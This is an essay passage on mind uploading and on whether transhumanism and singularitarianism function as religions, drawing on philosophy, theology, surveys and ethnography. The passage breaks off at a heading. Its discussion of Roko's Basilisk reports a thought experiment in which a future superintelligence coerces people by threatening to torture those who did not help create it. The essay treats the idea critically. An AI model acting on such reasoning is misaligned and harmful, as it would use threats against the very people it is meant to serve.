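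Moravec offers other methods "for the squeamish". One is a single high-resolution scan without surgery. In another, a person spends the prime of life wearing a computer, perhaps as eyeglasses, which learns to predict what they will do until it can fool their friends on the phone. When the person dies, the computer takes over. This computer is a simulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction, since it has only been shown to imitate the person's behavior, and it is hard to see why the person should expect to wake up in it.

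Moravec is motivated partly by fear of death, but he also wants to keep up with superintelligent machines. In *After Life* (1989), adapted from *Mind Children*, he complains that a long life would lose much of its point if we spent it listening to such machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk.

### How far the science has got

Neuroscientists have made progress with scanning, but only on a small scale. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) maps the whole brain of a fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (2025), by the MICrONS consortium of American laboratories, maps roughly a cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, with more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion connections. The team had also recorded the activity of some 75,000 of those neurons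 while the mouse was alive. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample, and nobody has mapped one in such detail.

Modelling is further behind. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) turned the fly's wiring into a computer model and correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and trigger feeding. The model treats each neuron as a simple unit that fires when its inputs reach a threshold, and it doesn't learn. It is useful, but it doesn't reproduce the mind of a particular fly, if flies have minds. The European Commission's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with one billion euros and the aim of emulating a human brain. It missed its 2023 target, as Paura had expected in 2019.

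Researchers make maps like these by cutting dead tissue into very thin slices and photographing them with electron microscopes. No one has built the harmless scanner Moravec described. Present methods suggest a procedure that would destroy the brain before starting the model, so the patient would not be awake to test the model with a button, as Moravec's patient does.

### The person as a pattern

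Moravec argues that the person who wakes up in the machine is the same person who was uploaded, and he distinguishes two views of identity. On the view he calls Body Identity, a person is the material of a particular human body and survives only if that material continues. On his own view, Pattern Identity, a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body. He calls the rest "mere jelly" and writes, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved."

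Moravec's test case is a matter transmitter, which scans a traveller atom by atom, takes him apart, and sends instructions to a receiver that builds a duplicate out of local atoms. A believer in Body Identity would say the transmitter kills the traveller, but Moravec thinks it moves him.

If there are two receivers and a traveller steps out of each, Moravec says both are you. He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which remains one message however many books it appears in. But a person keeps changing, so the two travellers will become different. He thinks that if one is killed at once, the person survives in the other, but that killing one after a year is the murder of a unique human being. He admits that he can't say exactly when one person becomes two.

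Moravec's position is more consistent than it sounds, but it requires him to treat survival as a matter of degree. After a year the two travellers are different people, so they can't both be identical to the one who set out, and neither has a better claim than the other. For Moravec, a backup tape from last month contains "a slightly different person", and restoring it after a fatal accident would save most of you. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued for a similar conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that what matters in survival is not identity but psychological continuity, which can branch.

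Someone who wants to live forever may find this disappointing. Moravec calls it an "evolutionary hangover" for a person with a recent backup to fear death, but that person still won't have any of the backup's future experiences. He also doesn't promise that individuals will last. He expects uploads to trade memories so freely that they will mostly remember other people's lives, and then "the very concept of you will become fuzzy". He would also merge human memories with those of whales and giant squid.

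### Soul, resurrection and escape

Believers in an immortal soul hold that each person has, or is, something immaterial that survives the body's death. Plato argued for this view, and many Christians share it. Believers in bodily resurrection hold that God will raise the dead in transformed bodies. A person can hold both beliefs. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, for example, held that a human being consists of body and soul, and that a soul separated from its body keeps an inclination to rejoin it.

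Paul says the risen body is not flesh and blood, which is hard to reconcile with Luke's gospel, where the risen Jesus has "flesh and bones". *Mormon Bodies and Mind Uploading* (2015), a Mormon defence of uploading, finds something a bit like it in the attempts of Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, and later Mormon authorities to reconcile such passages.

The Gnostics, a loose set of religious groups active around the second century, generally taught that an ignorant or hostile lesser god had made the material world, and that a divine spark in some people could escape it through special knowledge. Other Christians rejected this because they believed a good God had made matter and would redeem it.

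| | Immortal soul | Bodily resurrection | Gnostic escape | Uploading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What continues | An immaterial soul | The person, in a transformed body | A divine spark | A pattern of activity |
| What brings it about | The soul's own nature | An act of God | Saving knowledge | Engineering |
| What happens to matter | The soul can do without it | God renews it | The spark leaves it behind | The pattern still needs hardware |
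| Could there be two of you? | No | No, on the usual view | No | Yes |

Uploading resembles the immortal soul mainly in that the part of you that counts can leave your present body and carry on. They differ in almost every other way. An upload could be in two places as two people, and it would need a power supply, neither of which is true of a soul.

Mind uploading resembles resurrection in giving a person a new body, and the resemblance is strongest where Moravec and Kurzweil hope to bring back the dead. The physicist and Anglican priest John Polkinghorne described the soul in similar terms, as a pattern of information that God remembers and will embody again. A Christian who accepts this view faces the same problem as Moravec, that one pattern could be embodied twice, and can only answer that God would not make two copies.

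Paura objects that Christian resurrection comes after death, quoting the Catholic Catechism's teaching that "to rise with Christ, we must die with Christ". Uploading is supposed to avoid death. This difference applies to most people, but Paul expects some believers to be changed while still alive, and Moravec's gradual operation is more like their case.

The Gnostic comparison is the weakest of the three. Moravec disparages bodies made of protein, but he has nothing against matter, and he imagines building himself a body of neutrons to explore a neutron star. The science writer Margaret Wertheim, quoted in The Christian Century, observed that many cyberspace enthusiasts long to escape the body's limits but also "cling to the glories of physical incarnation". They dislike aging and dying, but the Gnostics' objection to the world was more fundamental.

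Critics often combine the soul and the resurrection when they describe transhumanism. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical site, sees parallels to the soul's departure from a failing body, a disembodied intermediate state, and resurrection in a glorified form. But the patient in Moravec's uploading scenario is never disembodied, since neurons or computer chips run the mind at every moment. A backup tape of the mind is a bit more like an intermediate state, though a stored file has no experience of waiting.

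### Is uploading disguised dualism?

Mind-body dualism, in the form that Descartes made famous, holds that mind and body are two different kinds of thing and that the mind could exist without the body. Most advocates of uploading are materialists who would reject this. Their critics reply that they believe it without admitting it. The argument goes like this:

1. Uploading takes the mind out of the body.
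2. Only a soul could exist outside the body.
3. So uploading assumes that there are souls.

An essay in The New Atlantis compares uploading to a voodoo priest's capture of a soul in a doll. Burdett and Leung argue that transhumanists claim to reject the supernatural but treat the world of information as a kind of supernatural realm. Moravec himself says that the pattern view has "clear dualistic implications", which gives the critics some support.

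The usual defence is functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the job it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist will say the first premise is ambiguous, because taking a mind out of *this* body is different from taking it out of *every* body. A song can move from a record to a hard drive, but it is gone if no recording, score or memory of it survives. Moravec writes that "you are not dead until the last copy is erased", which implies that you are dead once it is. Descartes's soul would survive the loss of all the copies. So the second premise is plausible only for a mind that needs no physical carrier, and uploading doesn't require such a mind.

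I think this answers the charge as stated, but it leaves unclear what moves. If a person is a pattern, like a song, the pattern can move from one machine to another, but it is abstract and so can't feel pain or pleasure. If a person is instead a particular running process, that process can feel things, but it is tied to the hardware it runs on. Copying a description of it to another machine starts a second process. Moravec speaks of "the pattern and the process" together, and so combines the pattern's ability to move with the process's ability to feel.

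Gradual replacement handles the problem of continuity better than scanning and copying does. Living bodies replace their matter all the time, and one process might continue through a surgeon's substitutions in the same way. With a destructive scan, the old process stops and a new one begins later, somewhere else. A functionalist can still call the second process a continuation of the first, but then needs an argument like Parfit's to explain why the patient should care. Current research is closer to destructive scanning than to gradual replacement.

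Functionalism may also be false, and materialists can take either side. A materialist who holds that consciousness depends on what neurons are made of, as digestion depends on actual chemicals, can reject uploading without believing in a soul.

Paura objects on different grounds that an upload is a puppet if it merely follows its programming, and has become something other than the original if it has a will of its own. He supports the first claim with Paro, a robot seal for elderly patients, which can never surprise them. But Paro imitates only an animal's outward behaviour, so it is weak evidence about emulating a mind. The second claim is odd because the original person also had a will of her own, and a successful copy would have the same will.

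### Herzfeld on resurrection

Noreen Herzfeld, who teaches computer science and theology at St. John's University in Minnesota, is the best-known theological critic of what she calls cybernetic immortality. She has contrasted it with Christian resurrection since 2002. As Geraci and Robinson summarize her early view, digital technology might offer advantages like those religions promise, but its advocates are at odds with most of what Christianity hopes for.

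She first objects to the metaphysics of uploading. In Christianity Today's *Your Brain Is Not a Computer* she says that uploading brings in a "quasi-Cartesian dualism", in which what matters about us is entirely separable from the body. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 15. Lutheran?* (2023), an interview with the theologian Ted Peters, she asks when she should copy her brain, since its connections change constantly, and which copy would be her if she made one in youth and another in old age. She adds that the gut has a "second brain" and that emotion, which guides even rational decisions, starts in the body.

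Moravec's answer to the question about timing is that each copy preserves you as you were when it was made. The points about the gut and the emotions show that scanning only the brain would leave a lot out, but scanning more of the body might still work. Moravec's definition of a person already includes what goes on in the body.

Herzfeld, who was raised Lutheran and is now a Quaker, also thinks that transhumanists undervalue bodies. Lutherans meet God through water, bread and wine, and Christians believe that God took on a human body with all its weaknesses. She asks whether an uploaded mind would languish without food, wine or the touch of another person. *From San Junipero to Eternity?* quotes a 1999 passage in which Bostrom had already answered a similar objection. He wrote that uploads could have virtual bodies and that their sex could be "as gloriously messy as one could wish". Herzfeld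 wants "the real, messy, vulnerable" thing, not a simulation. Her objection is stronger for wine than for sex, because two uploads in a virtual room would at least be meeting each other.

Her main religious objection is that uploading treats immortality as something people can achieve for themselves, while resurrection comes from God. The risen Jesus eats and drinks, and Thomas puts a hand in his wound, so the body is recognizably the one that died. But Jesus "did not cheat death", she says. He died, and God made a new future for him. She also finds something narcissistic in wanting to preserve one's own mind at the expense of later generations. An atheist could accept the remark about narcissism, but the rest of her objection depends on believing that God raises the dead. Someone who doesn't believe that can only hope for immortality through human effort.

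### Lorrimar on embodied minds

The theologian Victoria Lorrimar argues more gently in *Mind Uploading and Embodied Cognition* (2019), drawing on research into how thinking depends on the body beyond the brain, known as embodied cognition. Much of her evidence comes from metaphor. People speak of a warm welcome because affection once came with physical warmth, and they say that prices climb because the level in a glass rises as it fills. If ordinary concepts grow out of having a human body, a mind without one might gradually lose its understanding of them. She grants that an uploaded mind would remember its old body, much as people who go deaf late in life tend to keep their speech patterns.

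How much this threatens uploading depends on which version of embodied cognition is right, and Lorrimar reports three. In the first, our concepts depend on our senses and movements, which a good virtual body might supply. In the second, direct interaction with the world explains much of what psychologists used to attribute to representations in the head. That is worse for uploading, because the brain would contain less of what the scanner needs to copy. In the third, objects outside the skull can form part of the mind. This could support either side, because a brain scan would miss part of the mind, but a mind that already runs partly on notebooks and phones is not limited to neurons.

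Kurzweil's virtual bodies are partly an answer to this worry, because so much of our thinking is about physical needs and desires. Moravec expected uploads to outgrow their virtual bodies. Yet he also argued in *After Life* that the fastest route to intelligent machines was to build robots that see and move in the real world, as animals had to. His two positions illustrate an irony Lorrimar notes, that some transhumanists want to leave the body behind while many AI researchers are turning towards it.

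Part of her objection is a modest metaphysical claim that whatever mind a computer had could not really be a *human* mind, because human minds come in human bodies. An upload could still be conscious on this view, and could even be the same individual in a new condition. She also dislikes the contempt for flesh in phrases like "mere jelly". Unlike Herzfeld, she does not object to hope that comes from technology, and she denies that theology prohibits uploading. Paul's imperishable body would also differ radically from present life, so she thinks theologians should stop protesting that uploading is incompatible with their apocalyptic tradition and start asking how uploaded people would worship.

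## Whether these beliefs amount to a religion

Lorrimar's uploaded worshippers would presumably bring an existing religion with them. Other writers think the hope for uploading or the singularity is itself a religion. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "religion" means, which scholars have argued about for well over a century.

### Two ways to define religion

One way to define religion is by the content of people's beliefs. In 1871 the anthropologist Edward Tylor proposed a minimal definition of this kind, the belief in spiritual beings. Melford Spiro, a later anthropologist, defined religion as an institution whose members interact with superhuman beings in ways their culture has taught them, so belief without prayer, sacrifice or something similar is not enough.

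The other way to define religion is by its function, meaning what it does for people. The theologian Paul Tillich described faith as ultimate concern, what a person takes with unconditional seriousness. The sociologist Émile Durkheim stressed that shared beliefs and practices about sacred things bind people into a moral community. Another sociologist, J. Milton Yinger, saw religion as a group's struggle with the ultimate problems of life, including death. Together, these accounts describe religion as a source of ultimate meaning, community and consolation about death.

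Marxism and football fandom are useful comparisons, because people often call them religions although neither involves a god.

| | Gods or spirits | Ultimate meaning | Community | Consolation about death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularitarianism | No, but a superhuman machine is coming | Yes | Small and mostly online | Yes, for those who expect to live on |
| AI successionism | No, but a superhuman machine is coming | Yes | Hardly any | Little: something survives, but not you |
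| Marxism | No | Yes | Yes, in the party | Little: the cause outlives its members |
| Football fandom | No | For some fans | Yes, often for life | Slight |

Judged by their content, then, none of the four is a religion. The first two are less clear-cut, because Spiro required only superhuman beings, and a superintelligence would be superhuman by definition. But no superintelligence exists yet for anyone to interact with, and singularitarians seem more like people predicting a god than worshipping one.

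By function, all four are religions if doing one of the three jobs is enough. Football would then count too, since fans meet every week, wear the colours and sing together. Supporters of the German club Hamburger SV have their own burial ground near the stadium, and in 1998 some Argentines founded a church of Diego Maradona, partly in fun. If a movement has to do all three jobs, football probably doesn't count, and neither does successionism. Faggella's symposium was not much of a moral community, and the company researcher on the balcony got only about as much consolation as a dying Marxist gets from the thought of the revolution.

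Singularitarianism offers the most consolation of the four but less community than Marxism or football. So even under a strict functional definition, people can disagree about how much community a religion needs.

### Lists of religious features

Tirosh-Samuelson, a historian of Jewish thought at Arizona State University, makes the fullest scholarly case for the functional view in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith* (2012). She uses "secularist faith" to mean a hybrid in which transhumanists restate religious themes in worldly terms and also credit technology with a power to save that believers used to reserve for God.

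She begins with features that scholars of religion commonly find in the world's religions, such as belief in supernatural beings, a distinction between sacred and profane, a moral code, prayer, and a worldview that a group lives by. She then lists what transhumanism shares with traditional religions. Transhumanists pursue perfection, want to end poverty and sickness, expect the future to be better than the past, and hope for transcendence. They also have an eschatology, though they expect humans to bring about the end without God's help.

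The second list hardly overlaps with the first. It leaves out prayer and supernatural beings and instead includes aims that most Victorian reformers shared. Tirosh-Samuelson concludes that transhumanism functions as a religion "by all measures", but she also writes that it will eventually develop its own rituals, which implies that it had few or no rituals when she wrote.

Her case is stronger for some transhumanists than for others, as she recognizes. She calls those who want to enhance people now straightforwardly secular, but she finds the thinking of those who look forward to immortality in computers full of religious themes. The conclusion should apply only to the second group. She estimated that the whole movement had about 5,000 people.

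For that group she also borrows a comparison from the scholar Amarnath Amarasingam, who classed futurology as a new religious movement. He says such movements are loosely organized, claim special knowledge, promise a transfiguring experience, and nearly always depend on a charismatic leader. Tirosh-Samuelson casts Kurzweil as the leader and compares his following to a guru's. Amarasingam adds that these movements risk falling apart when the leader dies or loses credibility. This feature is more useful than most because it can be tested, and it already looks doubtful for belief in the singularity, which now has many advocates in AI companies who don't take their lead from Kurzweil.

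In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, draws religious parallels across the technology industry as a whole. He compares its celebrated founders to prophets and oracles, their interest in immortality to a longing to return to Eden, and the attempt to build a mind to God breathing life into Adam. He also finds a hell and a church, Anthony Levandowski's Way of the Future.

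The counterpart of hell in these beliefs is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from the internet forum LessWrong. In it, a future superintelligence that wanted to do as much good as possible would want to exist as early as possible. To make people hurry, it might commit itself to torturing anyone who knew it could exist but did not help build it. Merely hearing the argument would therefore put a person in danger. Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, removed the discussion and banned the subject, saying it had done psychological damage to some readers.

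Epstein calls the Basilisk a larger and more influential attempt than Levandowski's to organize a community of belief around fear of an artificial god. This is hard to accept, because the Basilisk has no members and the person with the most authority on the forum suppressed the idea instead of preaching it. The Basilisk does show that an argument about decision-making can frighten some atheists roughly the way a sermon on hell frightens some Christians.

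A general objection to both lists is that almost any movement whose members care a great deal would qualify. Tirosh-Samuelson's closing list includes authoritative texts and leaders, shared values, a direction to history and an ethical vision. Marxists have all of these, and their texts have carried far more authority than anything by Kurzweil. She might accept this, since she herself compares the early transhumanists' programme with communism. But if every large modern hope is a religion, calling transhumanism one is not very informative.

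Epstein's own career illustrates the difficulty of deciding what counts as a religion. He trained for ordination as secular humanist clergy under Sherwin Wine, a rabbi who did not believe in God. Organized humanism has congregations, and clergy whom members can call when a parent is dying. It functions much more like a religion than Google does, even though its beliefs are not religious at all.

An essay in The New Atlantis argues that biblical religion is fundamentally about a God who made the world, acts in it and expects certain things of people, and that most transhumanists believe none of this. It adds that people can hold both kinds of belief strongly and live by them without one being a substitute for the other. This is a fair account of the Bible, but as a general test of religion it would also exclude many Buddhists.

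The lists, like Geraci's four elements, are most persuasive where they are most specific. But someone can compare one hope, such as the return of the dead, with its Christian counterpart without first deciding whether the movement is a religion.

### What believers call themselves

Kurzweil has said both that people need a new religion and that his own view is not a matter of faith. He makes the first remark in a dialogue with Bill Gates in *The Singularity Is Near*. He tells Gates that a main role of religion has been to make death seem acceptable, because until recently nobody could do much about it. His new religion would keep the old respect for human life and add a respect for knowledge. It would have no charismatic leader, which seems at odds with Tirosh-Samuelson's description of him. When Gates asks about God, Kurzweil answers that there isn't one yet, but that there will be something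 close to one when intelligence has filled the universe.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Ray Kurzweil calls being a singularitarian a matter of understanding and denies that he was looking for a replacement for religion. He says he began studying technological trends to time his inventions well. His beliefs could still serve as a religion, because a belief can do that and also rest on evidence. But the evidence supports some parts of his forecast much better than others. Falling computer prices give some support to a prediction that computers will get cheaper, but very little to a prediction that the universe will "wake up".

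Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion", by which he may mean that people can adopt it on top of another religion or only that it resembles one. Either way, a founder's slogan is weak evidence of what his followers do, and reposting memes about energy and growth has little in common with worship.

Levandowski, a former Google engineer who had made a fortune from self-driving cars, went further than either of them. He registered Way of the Future with the US tax authorities as a church. Its purpose, according to the papers he filed, was the "realization, acceptance, and worship" of a godhead based on AI. In 2017 he told Wired that no word but "god" would do for something a billion times smarter than the smartest human, though he did not mean a god who makes lightning or causes hurricanes.

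He closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining funds, about $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization. The balance had not changed since 2017, which suggests the church received few donations. In November 2023 he announced a revival and told Bloomberg that, by his own count, "a couple thousand people" were joining him. If those people do worship an AI, theirs is the only movement discussed here that could meet a definition of religion by content, but it would do so only if the AI existed, which it does not.

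Prisco, the blogger who praised Geraci's fieldwork, runs the Turing Church. The Swiss broadcaster SRF reports that it has a Discord server, a Facebook page and a newsletter, but no altar or steeple. It aims to lead humanity to the next stage of evolution and to create God using technology. When a critic accused transhumanists of turning a technological utopia into a new religious movement, Prisco more or less agreed, but he preferred to call transhumanism an "unreligion", with many of religion's benefits and none of its drawbacks.

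Some transhumanists have urged their colleagues to accept the label "religion". Tirosh-Samuelson cites Gregory Jordan, who pointed out in 2006 that transhumanism already gives people direction and purpose. He thought future beings with the greatest powers possible in nature would be "supernatural" in a sense, and he expected a transhumanist religion to do without dogma. James Hughes, a sociologist and a leading figure in the movement, wanted transhumanists to develop symbols and rituals and to talk to people in established faiths, partly because safe enhancement for everyone would need a broad coalition. William Sims Bainbridge, the science official in Geraci's account, was less friendly to existing religions and predicted that technological immortality would make them largely obsolete.

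*From Atheism to Religious Transhumanism* (Cannon, 2024) introduces Lincoln Cannon as a philosopher and technologist who co-founded the Mormon Transhumanist Association in 2006 and was its president for ten years. When Epstein asked him about the resurrection of the dead and the singularity, Cannon replied, "In my mind they're the same thing."

Cannon also devised what he calls the New God Argument. In outline, it goes like this:

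1. We should trust that humanity will survive long enough to become superhuman.
2. Superhumans would probably be more compassionate than we are, because a civilization with so much power and little compassion would destroy itself.
3. If superhumans create many worlds like the one they came from, we probably live in a created world.
4. So we should trust that compassionate superhumans created our world, and they would qualify as God.

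The third step resembles the argument that we may live in a computer simulation. The second is weaker, since a civilization might survive through good policing, or because one ruler had defeated all the others. But the argument is openly theological, and its first premise explicitly rests on trust. Cannon shows, as Epstein argues, that sane people can worship God and technology at once. But Cannon already had a religion, so his example does little to help decide whether transhumanism is itself one.

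None of these descriptions settles whether the beliefs are a religion. Epstein observes that religion is a dirty word in the technology industry, which gives people a reason to deny having one. People also have reasons to claim one, such as publicity and tax exemption. SRF adds that a company that seems to be building a god will find investors easily.

### Surveys of believers and of everyone else

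Most transhumanists appear not to believe in God. First Things' *Transhumanism is Religion for Atheists* reports that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank, polled its readers and found that 59.88 percent were atheists and 10.78 percent were agnostics. Those percentages exactly match 100 atheists and 18 agnostics among 167 respondents, so the poll may have been small, and its respondents were self-selected.

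The article treats the result as further evidence that transhumanism is a religion, a desperate attempt to get the benefits of faith without God. The poll can't show that. If most respondents had been Christians, it would have been at least as easy to call the movement religious, so the actual result adds little support to the thesis.

Ordinary people's opinions are easier to measure. *The Transforming Relationship Between Humans and Technology* (Latzer, Festic and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,078 Swiss internet users aged 14 and over, conducted between June and August 2025. Respondents came from two online panels, and their answers were weighted to match the population. The margin of error is about three percentage points.

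Transhumanist beliefs turned out to be uncommon. The questions were about "convergent technologies", which combine computing with biology, nanotechnology and brain science:

| Belief about convergent technologies | All users | Regular users of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| They can develop people's physical and mental abilities | 21% | 30% |
| They can surpass what biological evolution achieved | 19% | 25% |
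| People have a moral obligation to use them | 14% | 17% |
| They can solve almost all of society's problems | 8% | 12% |

The first belief had become less common since 2023, when 27 percent held it, and so had the last, which 13 percent held that year. The first is also a very weak test of transhumanism, since someone might agree with it because of existing technology such as prosthetic arms.

Many more people, 45 percent, expected AI that would surpass humans in most or almost all areas of life. Of these, 59 percent thought it would arrive within five years, or about 27 percent of all users. SRF reported the 45 percent as people who "believe in" a future superintelligence, which makes a forecast sound like a religious belief. Few of these people have Kurzweil's hope. When asked how such AI would affect humanity, 60 percent of all users said the effect would be negative and 17 percent said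 positive.

Latzer and colleagues also used the survey to look for what they call an implicit everyday religion in the use of digital services, meaning behaviour that looks religious from the outside even if the user doesn't see it that way. They found that 23 percent sometimes felt a higher, inexplicable power was controlling the suggestions they received, down from 30 percent in 2023. A quarter began and ended the day with their favourite services, which could include WhatsApp and YouTube. Between 8 and 16 percent agreed with statements about experiences the researchers class as transcendent.

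Some of the statements sound more religious than others. Eight percent of respondents said the services helped them understand their purpose in life, which could be religious. But the most popular item in the transcendent group, with 16 percent, was that great trust in the services makes everyday life easier, and people might say the same about a reliable railway. Beginning and ending the day with the services could also be an ordinary habit.

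The survey is part of Latzer's broader argument, in *Digitalization, AI and the rise of techno-religion*, that digitalization both disenchants and re-enchants societies, and that a techno-religion shaped by transhumanism now competes with the usual understanding of the Enlightenment. In an interview with UZH News, the University of Zurich's news service, he granted that people do not regard their daily digital habits as religion. Under a functional definition, those habits can count as religion even if people don't see them that way. But if users' denials can't count against the claim, some other evidence must be able to, and the survey doesn't specify what.

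*Who Believes in Homo Deus?* surveyed 300 Germans and Austrians to test a questionnaire that tries to separate liberal, dystopian and radical ideas of a posthuman future. This would help with a problem in the Swiss research, which is how to distinguish people who expect such a future from people who want it.

### Who approves of uploading

A group led by the Finnish psychologist Michael Laakasuo has come closest to testing whether mind uploading serves the same purpose as a religion. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. In the basic version, participants read a story based on Moravec's gradual replacement, in which a scientist injects himself with tiny machines that take the place of the robot surgeon, and then judged what he had done.

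People who felt more anxious about death were more accepting of the scientist's mind transfer. People who condemn suicide were also more accepting, which suggests they thought he had survived. Science fiction fans approved strongly. People who value purity, or who are easily disgusted by sexual matters, tended to condemn him. Details that varied between versions of the story, such as whether the mind went into a chimpanzee or an android and whether the body lived or died, did not explain the results.

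In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) then asked 1,007 native English speakers about the afterlife as well, and measured their moral approval of a similar scientist from 1 to 7.

| Belief about death | Participants | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| The conscious personality ends with the body | 298 | 4.58 |
| Uncertain | 369 | 4.21 |
| It survives in some form | 340 | 3.91 |

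Participants who believed in an afterlife liked uploading least, though they might be expected to like it most if it appealed to people because it resembled the soul's survival. This fits the idea that people who lack religious hope want uploading as a substitute for it. So does the finding that participants who felt their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved of uploading less.

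The effects are small, though. The gap between the first and last groups is two thirds of a point, and believers were close to neutral, not hostile. The correlation between approval and the feeling of mattering was −0.19, so the two share less than 4 percent of their variation. Laakasuo and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and since they measured everything at one time, they can't tell what caused what. A more mundane possible explanation for the ranking is that people who believe in souls may worry that the scientist has lost his, which gives them a reason to object that atheists don't have.

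Approving of mind upload is also different from wanting it, since someone can think a stranger acted permissibly without wishing to do the same. In the earlier work, greater religiosity went with lower approval among Americans but not among Finns. In PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload*, Laakasuo said that his group had found no single explanation for people's reactions and that he could not make sense of the link with sexual disgust.

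The 2023 article describes an experiment by other researchers that gives better evidence about consolation. The prospect of extending life reduced atheists' fear of death, but the prospect of a soul living on did not. A technological hope therefore seems to offer atheists, at least, a consolation that a religious one can't.

Studies like these could eventually show why people approve of uploading, but not whether it would work. Even if fear of death explained all of the approval, the copied brain would be just as likely to be conscious, because that depends on facts about brains and computers. Fear of death also leads people to wear seat belts, which do protect them.

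The comparison group also matters for the poll of transhumanists. About 65 percent of the 2023 sample, which was not selected for an interest in transhumanism, were atheists or agnostics. The share among the think tank's readers was similar, at 71 percent, although far more of them were atheists rather than agnostics.

### Fieldwork among believers

The anthropologist Beth Singler, of the University of Zurich, compared two groups of believers in a 2019 article, *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism*. At a transhumanist conference in Britain, she heard people look forward to a space colony where technology would end suffering and death. They saw using up the Earth's resources as a necessary sacrifice. On the online forum LessWrong, she followed the alarm over Roko's Basilisk. Both groups consisted mainly of white men in their twenties who liked philosophy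 and rational debate.

Singler claims that anxiety about the future underlies both the hope and the despair. Both groups face a change too large for them to control, and the hopeful manage their fear by telling a story in which it turns out well. This would explain why the same people can move between the two moods, as Yudkowsky did, without changing their minds about how powerful the machines will be. It is also consistent with the finding that people who are more anxious about death tend to approve more of uploading.

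The evidence of anxiety is stronger for the despair than for the hope. Some readers of the Basilisk said that it frightened them. People at the conference sounded cheerful, and their anxiety is partly Singler's interpretation, so some of them may not have been anxious at all. If optimism counts as disguised anxiety, and pessimism also counts as anxiety, it is hard to see who could count against the thesis. A researcher could test it by measuring anxiety in both groups and in people of the same age who have no interest in AI. Fear of advanced AI also needs no special explanation if the technology really is dangerous.

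Singler has since looked at religious themes in conversations with AI itself. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long exchanges between the computer scientist Murray Shanahan and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, one of them about eschatology. It traces the imagery to sacred texts, new religious movements, science fiction and little-known online communities, without taking a position on whether the model is conscious. Shanahan deliberately steered the model towards these subjects and brought up Moravec's Mind Fire and the future Buddha himself, so the exchanges are evidence of how much religious material such a model can draw on when asked, but not of how often ordinary users want it.

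Abou Farman, an anthropologist at the New School, disagrees with those who see these beliefs as religion in disguise. For *On Not Dying* (2020), he did fieldwork among immortalists, who hope to extend their lives indefinitely by technical means. They include supporters of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. He argues that their projects grow out of secular thought. A secular person learns that there is no soul or afterlife and that the universe has no purpose, but still has to die and wants life to mean something. Immortalists try to resolve this with the ideas available to them, by redescribing the self as information and connecting it with the future of the cosmos. On this account, they face the same problem as religious people but may not have taken their answer from religion.

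*Machines for Making Gods* (2022), Jon Bialecki's ethnography of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, describes a group whose transhumanism is openly religious. The association's members include practising Mormons and people who have left the church. Mormons traditionally teach that humans can progress until they become gods. Members of the association think God intends humans to do this partly through technology, and they discuss cryonics and computer simulation as ways the dead might literally rise.

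Mormon transhumanism is religious by either definition. A practising Mormon transhumanist who loses confidence in Kurzweil's predicted dates still has a God to pray to, a scripture and a congregation, while a secular singularitarian in the same position can only go back to the arguments.

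## What it means to call a modern idea secularized theology

People who call the singularity secularized religion usually assume that both its questions and its answers came from religion, though Farman does not. For decades after the Second World War, German philosophers argued about whether modern ideas inherit religious answers or only religious questions. Their main example was the belief in progress, but most of what they said applies to the singularity with little change.

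"Secularization" usually means that religion is losing ground, as when fewer people go to church. The philosophers were arguing about a stronger claim, which Hans Blumenberg's *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983, first published in German in 1966) writes as "B is the secularized A". It means that a religious idea, A, turned into a worldly idea, B, and that nobody can properly understand B without knowing this. Blumenberg collected examples from other scholars, who had described the modern work ethic as monastic asceticism in worldly form, university examinations as the Last Judgment, and *Robinson Crusoe* as a Puritan's spiritual diary. He thought the formula had become far too easy to apply.

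### Three versions of the charge

The jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, claimed in 1922 that every important concept in the modern theory of the state was a theological concept in worldly form. In his account, the all-powerful God had become the all-powerful lawgiver. A state of emergency, in which a ruler suspends the law, corresponded to a miracle, in which God suspends the laws of nature. Robert Wallace, who translated Blumenberg, notes that Schmitt, unlike the others, thought secularization made a modern idea legitimate.

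Karl Löwith, a German philosopher who had gone into exile under the Nazis, argued in *Meaning in History* (1949) that the belief in progress is Christian eschatology without God. The publisher's summary of the book describes modern interpretations of history as "Christian in derivation and anti-Christian in result".

Eric Voegelin, an Austrian political philosopher who had fled to the United States, made a similar charge against political movements in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). He argued that Christians had expected fulfilment beyond history. Joachim of Fiore moved some of it into history by predicting an age of the Spirit, and modern movements tried to bring about the final perfection themselves. Voegelin called this immanentizing the eschaton, which means bringing the last things into this world. He thought the mistake was to treat an article of faith as an observable fact, since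 nobody can know where history is going without having seen all of it.

Voegelin applied this to Puritan revolutionaries, Auguste Comte, Karl Marx and the Nazis, and called them all Gnostics because they claimed a knowledge of history that could bring salvation. The name is odd for people who wanted to remake the world, since the ancient Gnostics wanted to leave it. His category is also too broad to tell us much about the people in it, since it covers both Comte, who wanted scientists to guide society, and Hitler.

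### Löwith's argument in steps

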